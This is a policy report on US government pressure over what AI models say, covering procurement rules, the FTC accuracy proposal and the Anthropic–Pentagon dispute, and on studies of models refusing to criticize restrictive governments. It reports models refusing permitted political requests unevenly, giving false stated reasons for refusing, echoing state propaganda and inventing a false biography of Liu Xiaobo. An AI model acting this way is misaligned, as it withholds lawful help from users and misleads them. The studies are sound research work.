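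## US federal pressure through contracts and consumer-protection law

US federal officials can influence what AI models say through the government's own purchases of AI products and through enforcement of the law against deceptive advertising. Neither power depends on a safe harbor. The evidence here concerns AI companies directly, so it doesn't require extrapolating from social networks. Most of it consists of rules, drafts and lawsuits, which are better evidence of what officials want from models than of how any model has changed.

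### The "woke AI" order

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general wrote to four companies about their chatbots' rankings of presidents. The same month, Donald Trump signed an executive order on which AI models federal agencies may buy. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI.

In the White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Trump complained that one major model had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in its pictures, and that another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. The refusal is a failure of neutrality as defined here, because the model treated similar requests differently, while changing the Vikings' race or sex is a failure of accuracy. Trump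 blamed such results on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which he called a destructive ideology.

Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models developed in line with two principles:

- *Truth-seeking.* The model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideological neutrality.* The model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI." Its developer may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

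The neutrality principle is milder than the order's title suggests, because a company can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. The penalty is mainly financial. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor pays for removing the model.

On December 11, 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the principles. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask every language model vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for system prompts, the types of output that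 filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics.

The agency can also ask about any changes made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government. A company that had adjusted its model to comply with Indian or Colorado rules would have to tell the agency. The list doesn't include changes made at the request of federal officials, and the vendor gives its answers to the agency, not the public.

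Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026) argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that these rules are easy to satisfy. Vendors test their own models, and agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable," although most major developers already had contracts. She also doubts the administration wants to enforce the principles evenly. Her organization and others warned OMB that Grok broke the order, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent skepticism about the Holocaust death toll. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling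 the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh," but the administration kept expanding Grok's use, including on a Defense Department platform available to more than three million people.

There could be an innocent explanation for the lack of enforcement against Grok, since the government's version may behave differently from the public one and outsiders cannot test it. But Grok was the most obvious candidate for enforcement.

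### What a buyer may ask for

The government argues that, like any buyer, it may choose what it buys. An agency that puts a chatbot on a benefits website can reasonably want one that doesn't lecture applicants about politics, just as it expects its clerks not to campaign at the counter. Trump wrote in the order that federal officials should be cautious about regulating how privately sold AI models work, and he limited the order to purchasing, so a company that dislikes the terms can sell to other customers.

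Critics reply that the condition also affects the models other customers use. The order covers how a model is *developed*, and developers usually sell much the same model to all their customers. In August 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three other groups objected to a contract clause based on the order, warning that it could push developers to modify their models to suit a particular administration's political aims (EPIC 2026).

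Whether a change made for federal customers also reaches the public depends on how the company makes it. A separate system prompt for federal customers would leave the public version unchanged, and OMB's guidance mentions customizable system instructions as one of the controls an agency can ask about. A company that retrained its model for the government would probably release the retrained model to everyone. There seems to be no public evidence that any company has done this because of the order.

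Hickok reports that xAI offered Grok to agencies for 42 cents each under an 18-month contract, and that OpenAI had a $1 contract. These fees are too small to matter, so the companies presumably want something else, such as larger contracts later or the administration's goodwill, and officials can withhold both.

In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a condition that required groups to adopt policies opposing prostitution in order to receive federal money for fighting AIDS abroad. The Court objected that the condition controlled what the groups said outside the program the government was paying for. By that reasoning, a requirement for the chatbot on a federal website is probably lawful, but one for the ChatGPT that a student uses at home probably isn't. A rule about how a company develops one model for both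 uses falls between these cases, and no court appears to have ruled on the order.

### How the wording changed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. Its first draft, in March, went well beyond the order. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) reports that the draft required a license for "any lawful" government purpose and barred models from refusing tasks because of the company's own discretionary policies. According to another law firm, Fox Rothschild (2026), it also called DEI an "ideological dogma."

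GSA released a second draft of its AI contract clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes it as a considerable retreat, with clearer protections for contractors. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The version GSA adopted took effect on October 19, though the agency still plans a formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

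| Version | What the model or its maker had to do | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, July 2025 | Truth-seeking and neutrality, with DEI named as a dogma | End the contract after giving time to fix the problem, and charge removal costs |
| OMB guidance, December 2025 | The same principles, without naming DEI | Ask for documents, and end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct the problem |
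| GSA draft, March 2026 | The principles, with DEI named again, and no refusals based on company policy | Test the model, suspend it and charge removal costs, with no guaranteed time to fix the problem |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | The principles, without naming DEI or banning refusals | Charge removal costs only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective | Test for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and suspend use at any time |

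The final clause requires less of the company than the order did. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan judgments are mostly gone. However, the government kept its right to test for ideology even though it removed most of the text explaining what it would test for.

The final clause also requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially increases bias in the model's output or makes it less truthful. Federal buyers will therefore learn of some updates that aren't announced to ordinary users.

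### Anthropic and the Defense Department

GSA's March draft would have stopped companies from enforcing their own limits on federal use. It came during a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, over such limits. The department began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with the company in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

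The disagreement was about uses of the model, not its political answers, but it shows what the federal government can do to an AI provider that refuses a demand and publicly criticizes the government.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth acted against Anthropic on February 27 and March 3, 2026, after negotiations failed. They designated the company a supply chain risk to national security, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The General Services Administration (GSA) also removed Anthropic from its contract programs, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026).

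The department had made two designations under different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic 2026). Both statutes cover the risk that someone will sabotage or subvert a product the government relies on. Section 3252 of Title 10 refers to sabotage by "an adversary," while Section 4713 of Title 41 refers to "any person," which is easier to apply to an American company.

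| | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | Suspended on March 26 | Court refused to suspend it on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful and permanently blocked, August 27 | Upheld by two votes to one, September 25 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco wrote in March that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude." Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as calling the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation." The government appealed. In August, after seeing the documents the government had submitted to justify its actions, Lin called the record "slim" and ruled for Anthropic. Huamani (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, writes that she found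 the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, she also found due process violations and left the department free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

The Washington court was more receptive to the department. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had enough grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was considering further review. As of early December 2026, no later ruling appears to have changed either result, so one designation is blocked and the other stands.

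#### Punishment or a buyer's choice

Nobody in the case disputed that the department could stop buying from a supplier whose terms it disliked. A measure starts to look like punishment when it goes beyond the buyer's own needs. A civilian agency that uses Claude to summarize letters has no stake in autonomous weapons, and a defense contractor's accountants can use it for work that involves no military system. The department could also have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, but the law blog Notice & Comment notes that it invoked a rarely used statute instead.

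Government lawyers in the San Francisco case gave an assurance that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley. That restriction was much narrower than the ban on "any business" that Hegseth and Trump had announced.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to in headlines. The designation that survived restricts the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work, which is fairly close to a buyer deciding what goes into its own products. The department can argue that ending its contract would not have removed Claude from weapons or software that contractors supply. However, the word "risk" may give Anthropic's other customers the impression that the product is dangerous, even if the restriction doesn't apply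 to them.

Motive is harder to sort out than scope, because Anthropic had both refused the department's terms and publicly criticized the department. An official may lawfully drop a supplier for refusing the terms but may not punish it for the criticism, and a single decision can be made for both reasons. A company that publicly refused to soften its chatbot's answers about a president would probably have a stronger case, since the government could not explain its reaction by pointing to a military use. Even so, the San Francisco case took about six months to reach a final judgment, and a smaller company might not survive that long without its federal customers.

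### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. It would apply to chatbots that anyone uses, whoever pays for them. The legal theory resembles the one in the Missouri letters, but it comes from an agency with nationwide authority. Its reasoning has four steps:

1. AI companies promise, openly or by implication, the best answer that technology and resources allow. Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a law firm, notes that the FTC quotes the companies' own marketing as evidence.
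2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect a chatbot to aim for accuracy.
3. A company breaks that expectation if it deliberately steers answers toward some other goal without telling users. Steptoe, another law firm, lists the motives that the FTC mentions, including state laws, public pressure over politically sensitive answers, and the developer's own policy views.
4. Undisclosed steering is therefore probably deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business conduct.

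The theory does not cover unintentional errors. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the FTC distinguishes steering from "hallucinations," the falsehoods that models produce because of technical limits.

#### State laws and Executive Order 14365

The FTC also says that a company cannot defend its steering by pointing to a state law that required it. Its example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it says pushes companies to avoid answers that might lead to a disparate impact, meaning an unintended worse result for one group. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot to rank job applicants, the ranking favors men, and the developer adjusts the model to even out the results. If the adjustment makes the ranking less accurate and users don't know about it, the FTC would call that deception, even if Colorado law required the adjustment.

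In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which aims to limit state regulation of AI. GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* quotes the order's criticism of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes." The order directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC (2026) responded that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with the federal scheme.

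Colorado's lawmakers had already repealed the original rules, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The FTC called the law "recently revised," but its objection fits the earlier version better.

The FTC's remarks on disclosure weaken its case against state laws. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC accepts that a company may avoid deceiving anyone by describing its model's aims truthfully. A company could then adjust its model for Colorado, tell its users so, and obey both governments. The FTC would have to rely on the looser argument that the state law interferes with a federal purpose. It would also have to persuade a judge, because, as the law firm BCLP points out, a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance.

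#### What disclosure would involve

A disclosure has to be prominent enough to change what consumers expect, so a line in the terms of service is not enough. This standard is stricter than the transparency requirement in the "woke AI" order, which a vendor can meet by giving documents to an agency. Some developers already publish long documents on how they want their models to behave, but few users read them, so the FTC might not consider them sufficient.

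Requiring disclosure could in principle help with hidden state influence. If a company quietly softened its model's answers about a cabinet secretary because the secretary's staff had phoned, the FTC's theory would cover that undisclosed steering. A chatbot that openly declines election questions would be safer under that theory than one that answers but leaves out awkward facts, because its users know they are missing something.

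The weakness is that the FTC would have to bring the case, and it is unlikely to pursue a company for obeying the White House. The five-seat commission approved the proposal by two votes to none, after Trump had removed its two Democratic members in 2025. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that public comments would help it form a policy that advances Trump's goal of American dominance in AI.

#### Objections to the statement

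Keith Fentonmiller, in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026), calls the theory a novel way to control what chatbots say. He complains that the FTC doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. He also argues that the commission ignored Supreme Court precedent, including the 2011 ruling in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association that free-speech protection does not vary when a new medium appears.

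The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposes the Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth" and urge the commission to return to ordinary consumer protection. EFF filed joint comments with two other groups. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, filed a separate comment, *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026).

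The FTC can reply that it would enforce the company's promise without regulating the chatbot's answers. That reply is convincing when a company has secretly broken a specific promise, but here the FTC infers the promise from general marketing, and almost any design choice could break it. For example, a chatbot that softens a grim prognosis for a frightened patient gives up some accuracy to be kind, and hardly anyone would call that fraud. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues more broadly that the FTC misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. In the job-applicant example, the unadjusted ranking may accurately predict whom the employer would have hired in the past and still be wrong about who would do the job best.

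The public comment period closed on July 31. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) predicted that the commission would mostly ignore the comments. The commission does not appear to have issued a final statement by early December 2026.

### Each party's accusation against the other

Republicans had accused the Biden administration of much the same conduct before Trump returned to office. In *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a December 2024 interim report, the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee alleged that Biden officials had pressed AI developers to build the administration's views on equity, bias and misinformation into their models. In March 2025, the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, wrote to 16 technology companies asking for their communications with the Biden administration about AI.

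The accusation has some basis. In 2023 the Biden White House announced commitments from leading AI companies that included research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. Officials called the commitments voluntary, but a company that expects regulation may not feel free to refuse. However, one party's staff wrote the report, and a promise to research bias is very different from a demand for a particular answer.

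The staff recommended that the federal government stay out of private companies' decisions about misinformation and bias in their models. Trump's purchasing order might be consistent with that recommendation if it affects only what agencies buy. The FTC's proposal is much harder to reconcile with the recommendation, because the commission would judge whether private companies had corrected for bias in the wrong way. Democrats also reversed their position. Senator Edward Markey, who supports federal rules against discrimination by algorithms, urged AI companies in 2025 to resist Trump's order.

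The Biden and Trump administrations both said they wanted to remove bias. A model that copies its training data may draw a man nearly every time it is asked for a picture of a doctor. Many Biden supporters see this as a bias the developer should correct, while many Trump supporters see the correction itself as biased. The government's demands can therefore reverse when power changes hands, even if both sides are sincere.

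### Policing neutrality without a definition

A government could enforce part of a neutrality requirement without deciding what is true. One tool is paired prompts, which OMB's guidance already mentions. An agency could ask a model for the same joke or criticism about leaders of both parties, publish the test in advance, and limit how far the results may differ. Officials would still have to decide which requests are alike, but the company and a judge could both see the standard.

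GSA's final clause leaves out those safeguards, because the government can assess a model on "other factors" it chooses. Suppose an even-handed model has a 5% chance of failing any single test by bad luck. If officials run 20 independent tests and object to any failure, the chance that the model fails at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so an official who wanted to drop a company would usually find a reason. The final clause does reduce one risk in the March draft by capping the contractor's liability for removal costs at 25% of the affected order.

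Paired prompts don't settle questions of fact, so they would not have caught Grok's claims about South Africa, which were false whoever asked. To judge such claims, a government needs a standard of truth, and it will sometimes have an interest in the answer. The America.gov chatbot was following the truth-seeking principle when it rejected the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election, and the next day it stopped answering the question.

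Under its closing provisions, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States in court. Only the administration can therefore decide under the order that a federal chatbot has favored the president, and nobody outside the government could use it to object.

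## Tests of whether models refuse to criticize restrictive governments

Outsiders can't see most of what officials ask of AI providers, but anyone can give a model the same request about different governments and compare the answers. These tests examine AI systems directly, so they don't require extrapolating from social networks. They are good at detecting unequal treatment but not at identifying who caused it.

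### The Oversight Board's test

In March 2026 the Oversight Board put seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It published the results in July. Two of the requests were for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick critical of a leader or government. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the leader or government had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The other two were for an argument justifying violence against the leader or government and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

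The Board chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). In each place it picked four targets: an office such as "the King," a named leader, a ruling institution, and the government in general. It sent every request five times, for a total of 7 × 10 × 4 × 10 × 5 = 14,000 requests. Of these, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses.

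The Board wrote all the requests in English and sent them from an Australian internet address to models running mostly on American servers. It used the developer interface instead of the chatbot apps and switched off the cloud services' additional safety filters. Its automatic classifier agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 390 responses. The definition of refusal was fairly broad and included writing a flattering limerick instead of a satirical one.

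| Type of request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% |
| Yes-or-no opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Material involving violence | 94% | 92% |

The gap on critical material is unlikely to be due to chance. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places as for the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.75 to 27. The interval is wide because the comparison covers only ten places, a limit that repeating questions does not remove.

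#### The spread between models

Most of the gap comes from some of the models. The Board gives these rates for flyers and limericks, out of about 200 requests per model in each group:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
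| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

The overall averages imply that the two remaining models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, together refused roughly two-thirds of the requests about restrictive places.

Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 treated the two groups alike. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests in each. However, Grok 4 Fast refused 89% of violent requests about restrictive places and 61% of those about permissive ones, the only sizable gap of that kind in the study.

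For opinion requests, by contrast, equal refusal rates hid unequal answers. The two DeepSeek models almost never refused to give an opinion. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's opinions about Chinese leaders and institutions were favorable. DeepSeek-R1's opinions were favorable to Chinese targets 84% of the time and to Turkish ones 2% of the time.

These results are for particular model versions in March 2026. The Board shortens model names, so its "Claude Sonnet 4" is version 4.5 and its "Claude Opus 4" is version 4.1. By September, Liu, Yu and colleagues were testing Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash (*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, 2026), which had replaced Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The three companies have released newer models since. The newer versions may do better or worse.

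#### Taiwan

Taiwan doesn't punish criticism of its leaders, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above one of the five restrictive ones. The restrictive place it exceeded was probably Turkey, since Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Recep Tayyip Erdoğan that the Board requested.

Several rows in the Board's table of refusal rates for Taiwan contradict its text. The table lists Gemini 3 Flash as refusing 25% of the requests about Taiwan, although the Board writes that this model refused no request for critical material about anyone. The rows for the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models all seem to have the wrong labels. Taiwan is one of five permissive places, so a model's overall refusal rate for those places should be about a fifth of its Taiwan rate plus four-fifths of its rate for the other four. For the row labeled Gemini 3 Flash, this gives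 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 2.6% ≈ 7%, which is the rate the Board reports elsewhere for DeepSeek-V3. The rates in the table above come from the Board's text, so they avoid this problem.

Mislabeled rows don't affect the average refusal rate across all ten models, which is 23.5% for Taiwan and about 11% for the other four permissive places. They don't affect the Claude figures either, because the Claude rows match the text. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other four places, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% and 7.5%.

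Taiwan doesn't enforce a law against insulting the president, so such a law can't explain the refusals. DeepSeek's models were not the most reluctant, although one might expect them to be if the refusals came from Beijing's rules for Chinese companies. The models may have learned to treat Taiwan as a delicate subject, whatever the request, because so much of the text about it concerns a dispute with China.

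### Four explanations for the gap

When the Board requested flyers against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, Gemini 3 Pro almost always mentioned criminal penalties or lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch, apparently as the reason for the refusal. In one refusal it wrote that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws," though the request came from Australia, where those laws don't apply.

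The reason a model gives for refusing may not be the actual cause, because the model generates that reason like any other text, by producing what fits the text before it. Articles about people who criticize the Thai king usually mention the law against doing so, so a refusal to criticize him is likely to mention it too, whatever caused the refusal. The stated reason can also be plainly false, as when models cited a rule against criticizing any leader and then wrote flyers against Donald Trump.

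Training data is one possible cause. Text about Saudi Arabia or Thailand contains many reports of critics going to prison, and a model may learn from them to avoid such criticism. The Oversight Board suspects that weak associations like this explain some of the differences, and that the more consistent refusals come from later training. But Google presumably trained Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on fairly similar text, and only one of them refused.

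The models may also have been cautious about the user's safety. They refused flyers more often than limericks, and a protest flyer is riskier to be caught with in Riyadh. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% mentioned "risk" in the accompanying reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 for permissive places. That reasoning is no more reliable a guide to why a model answered as it did than the explanation it gives when refusing, but the difference is large.

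The wording of the flyer request makes this explanation more plausible than the Board allows. The request begins "There is a protest in", names the country and doesn't mention Australia, so a model could sensibly assume that the user was in that country. The Board may be right to worry that people who want to demonstrate in Brisbane against Saudi Arabia would get less help, but it didn't test a request for a flyer to hand out there.

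Company policy could produce the gap without anyone intending it. All six developers tell users not to break local laws, and a model that has learned this rule too broadly could apply Thai law to users in Australia. Suzor, a Board member who worked on the study, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate due diligence, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the effects.

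The remaining explanation, a state demand, seems the weakest for most of the refusals. If a Thai official had persuaded Google to protect the king, the official would presumably have wanted both Gemini models to do so. There is also no public sign that Cambodia has asked Meta to have Llama protect King Norodom Sihamoni, although Llama refused all five flyers against him. A state demand is a more plausible explanation for DeepSeek's refusals on China, because Chinese law requires providers to keep such content out of their models' answers.

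The Board doesn't claim to know which explanation is right, and its test couldn't have shown which one is. The requests differ only in the country and its leaders, but changing the country from Japan to Saudi Arabia also changes the law, the danger to protesters, the tone of the training text and the likelihood that a government will pressure a company. All four would push refusals in the same direction. Sending 140,000 requests instead of 14,000 would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't separate the explanations.

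The study could also have missed state pressure. A company that wants to satisfy one government at the lowest cost will filter answers in that country, probably in its consumer app. The Board was in Australia, used the developers' interface and turned the cloud services' filters off.

### Training text that governments write

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) provides separate evidence for the training-data explanation. It reports six linked studies of how government-controlled media gets into models and how it affects them. Five of the studies concern China.

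The researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched for long passages from these articles in CulturaX, a public collection of training text with about 189 million Chinese-language documents. More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, about 41 times as many as come from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so a developer that excluded those sites would still include most of the matching documents.

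Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested indirectly whether that data included the state articles. They took 20-word phrases typical of the articles, gave several Claude and GPT models the first ten words, and checked whether they could finish the phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

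Researchers further trained separate copies of Llama 2, an older open model with little Chinese in its training data, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted news articles, the model gave more favorable answers in Chinese about China's government than the original did almost 80% of the time. State-controlled news without a script had a weaker effect, and a random sample of other Chinese web text had the weakest. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news answered that China is not an autocracy, while the one trained on general web text still answered that it is.

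The researchers then put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing the language of each prompt, and 75.3% of the time they chose the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favorable to China's government. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as they would by guessing. When an AI model did the judging, the figures were 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

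The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. The less free a country's press, the more favorably the models answered questions about its rulers in its own language compared with English. All of these commercial models are now old, but the political science site Good Authority reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

Of the six studies, only the Llama experiment demonstrates a cause, because it changed the training text and observed the result, though in a small model. The others are consistent with that cause but could be explained in other ways, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, Chinese-language writing might be more favorable to China for reasons other than state control.

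Their mechanism also only partly explains the Oversight Board's results. They measured how favorable an answer was, not whether the model refused, and the effects were strongest in the local language, whereas the Board tested models only in English. Training on state media that praises a king might lead a model to praise him too, but it is less obvious why it would lead the model to refuse to write a limerick.

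The mechanism still matters for safeguards, because a company could truthfully report that it had received no demands from Beijing while its model repeated Beijing's phrases. Users of smaller languages may be more exposed to this repetition. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembles 118 million state media articles, finds that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web text in Uyghur.

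### Chinese and American models compared

China's demands on AI providers are the clearest of any state's, since its rules are public and its regulator tests models before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60%, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

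Instead of refusing to answer, one Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu tried to rule out explanations other than state influence. If Chinese training text fully explained the refusals, the language of the question should matter most, but switching from Chinese to English changed refusal rates much less than switching from a Chinese to an American model. If the Chinese companies had weaker technology or different customers, their models should also have done badly on harmless topics, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions.

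Pan and Xu also made a rough before-and-after comparison. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before China's rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the three Chinese models released afterward. But the models come from different companies, only one predates the rules, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its openness. They don't claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

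Liu and colleagues have the best recent design, because they compared each model with itself. They wrote 72 lawful, nonviolent political requests and made three versions of each, set in China, in a foreign democracy (Washington and Atlanta, for example) and in an invented place. The versions differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Kimi, a Chinese model, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in China and pointed the user to official channels.

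| Developers | Refused, set in China | Refused, set in a foreign democracy | Refused, set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Each column covers the same model, so the model's general caution can't explain the difference between them. The results for invented places show that a reaction to place names doesn't explain it either.

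China's provider rules don't bind OpenAI or Anthropic, yet their models also treated China differently, by about 23 percentage points. Something else must produce that gap, perhaps concern for the user's safety. If it affects Chinese models equally, it accounts for 23 points of their 62-point gap, and the other 39 come from something particular to Chinese developers. The law is the obvious candidate, but Chinese companies also differ in their training text and safety methods, and Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't separate these possible causes.

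One result points toward the state's concerns rather than general caution. Research on Chinese censorship has found that it targets collective action more than criticism. Across all three settings, the Chinese models refused 24% of requests to express support for the government and 54% of requests to organize people in support of it. A company that feared only insults to the country's leaders would have no reason to refuse to help organize a pro-government rally. Organizing had much less effect on refusals when the activity wasn't political. American models also refused requests to organize more often than requests to express opinions, but the gap was about half as large.

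Comparing national averages is much less reliable. Liu and colleagues also measured how much wider the gap between Chinese and American models was for political requests than for other harmful ones. The difference was 18 points but not statistically significant, and it fell to about −1 when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. A claim about "Chinese models" can therefore depend on which American models the researchers chose.

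The language of a test also affects what it detects. When Liu and colleagues repeated the requests in Chinese, the Chinese models dodged the request without openly refusing in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. An English-language count of refusals, like the Oversight Board's, would miss most of these evasions. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* describes how a model's home region influences its training text, the languages it supports and its moderation rules together, which makes it hard to tell which of them produced an answer.

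### Russian outlets the EU has banned

Chatbots can also reproduce content that a state has restricted. The EU blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked six chatbots for news from sanctioned Russian outlets. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok gave full summaries with links and word-for-word excerpts, and did not consistently mention the sanctions. Google's Gemini and Vibe, from the French company Mistral, resisted at first but complied after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused throughout.

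Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that chatbots sometimes provided this content even after reading web pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions.

RSF's requests named the outlets, but most users would never ask for RT by name. An earlier test, which Euronews (2026) reported in July, was closer to ordinary use. Researchers asked five models in English, French and German about propaganda narratives from another sanctioned Russian outlet, and 16.6% of the answers used the outlet's material in a way that could serve propaganda.

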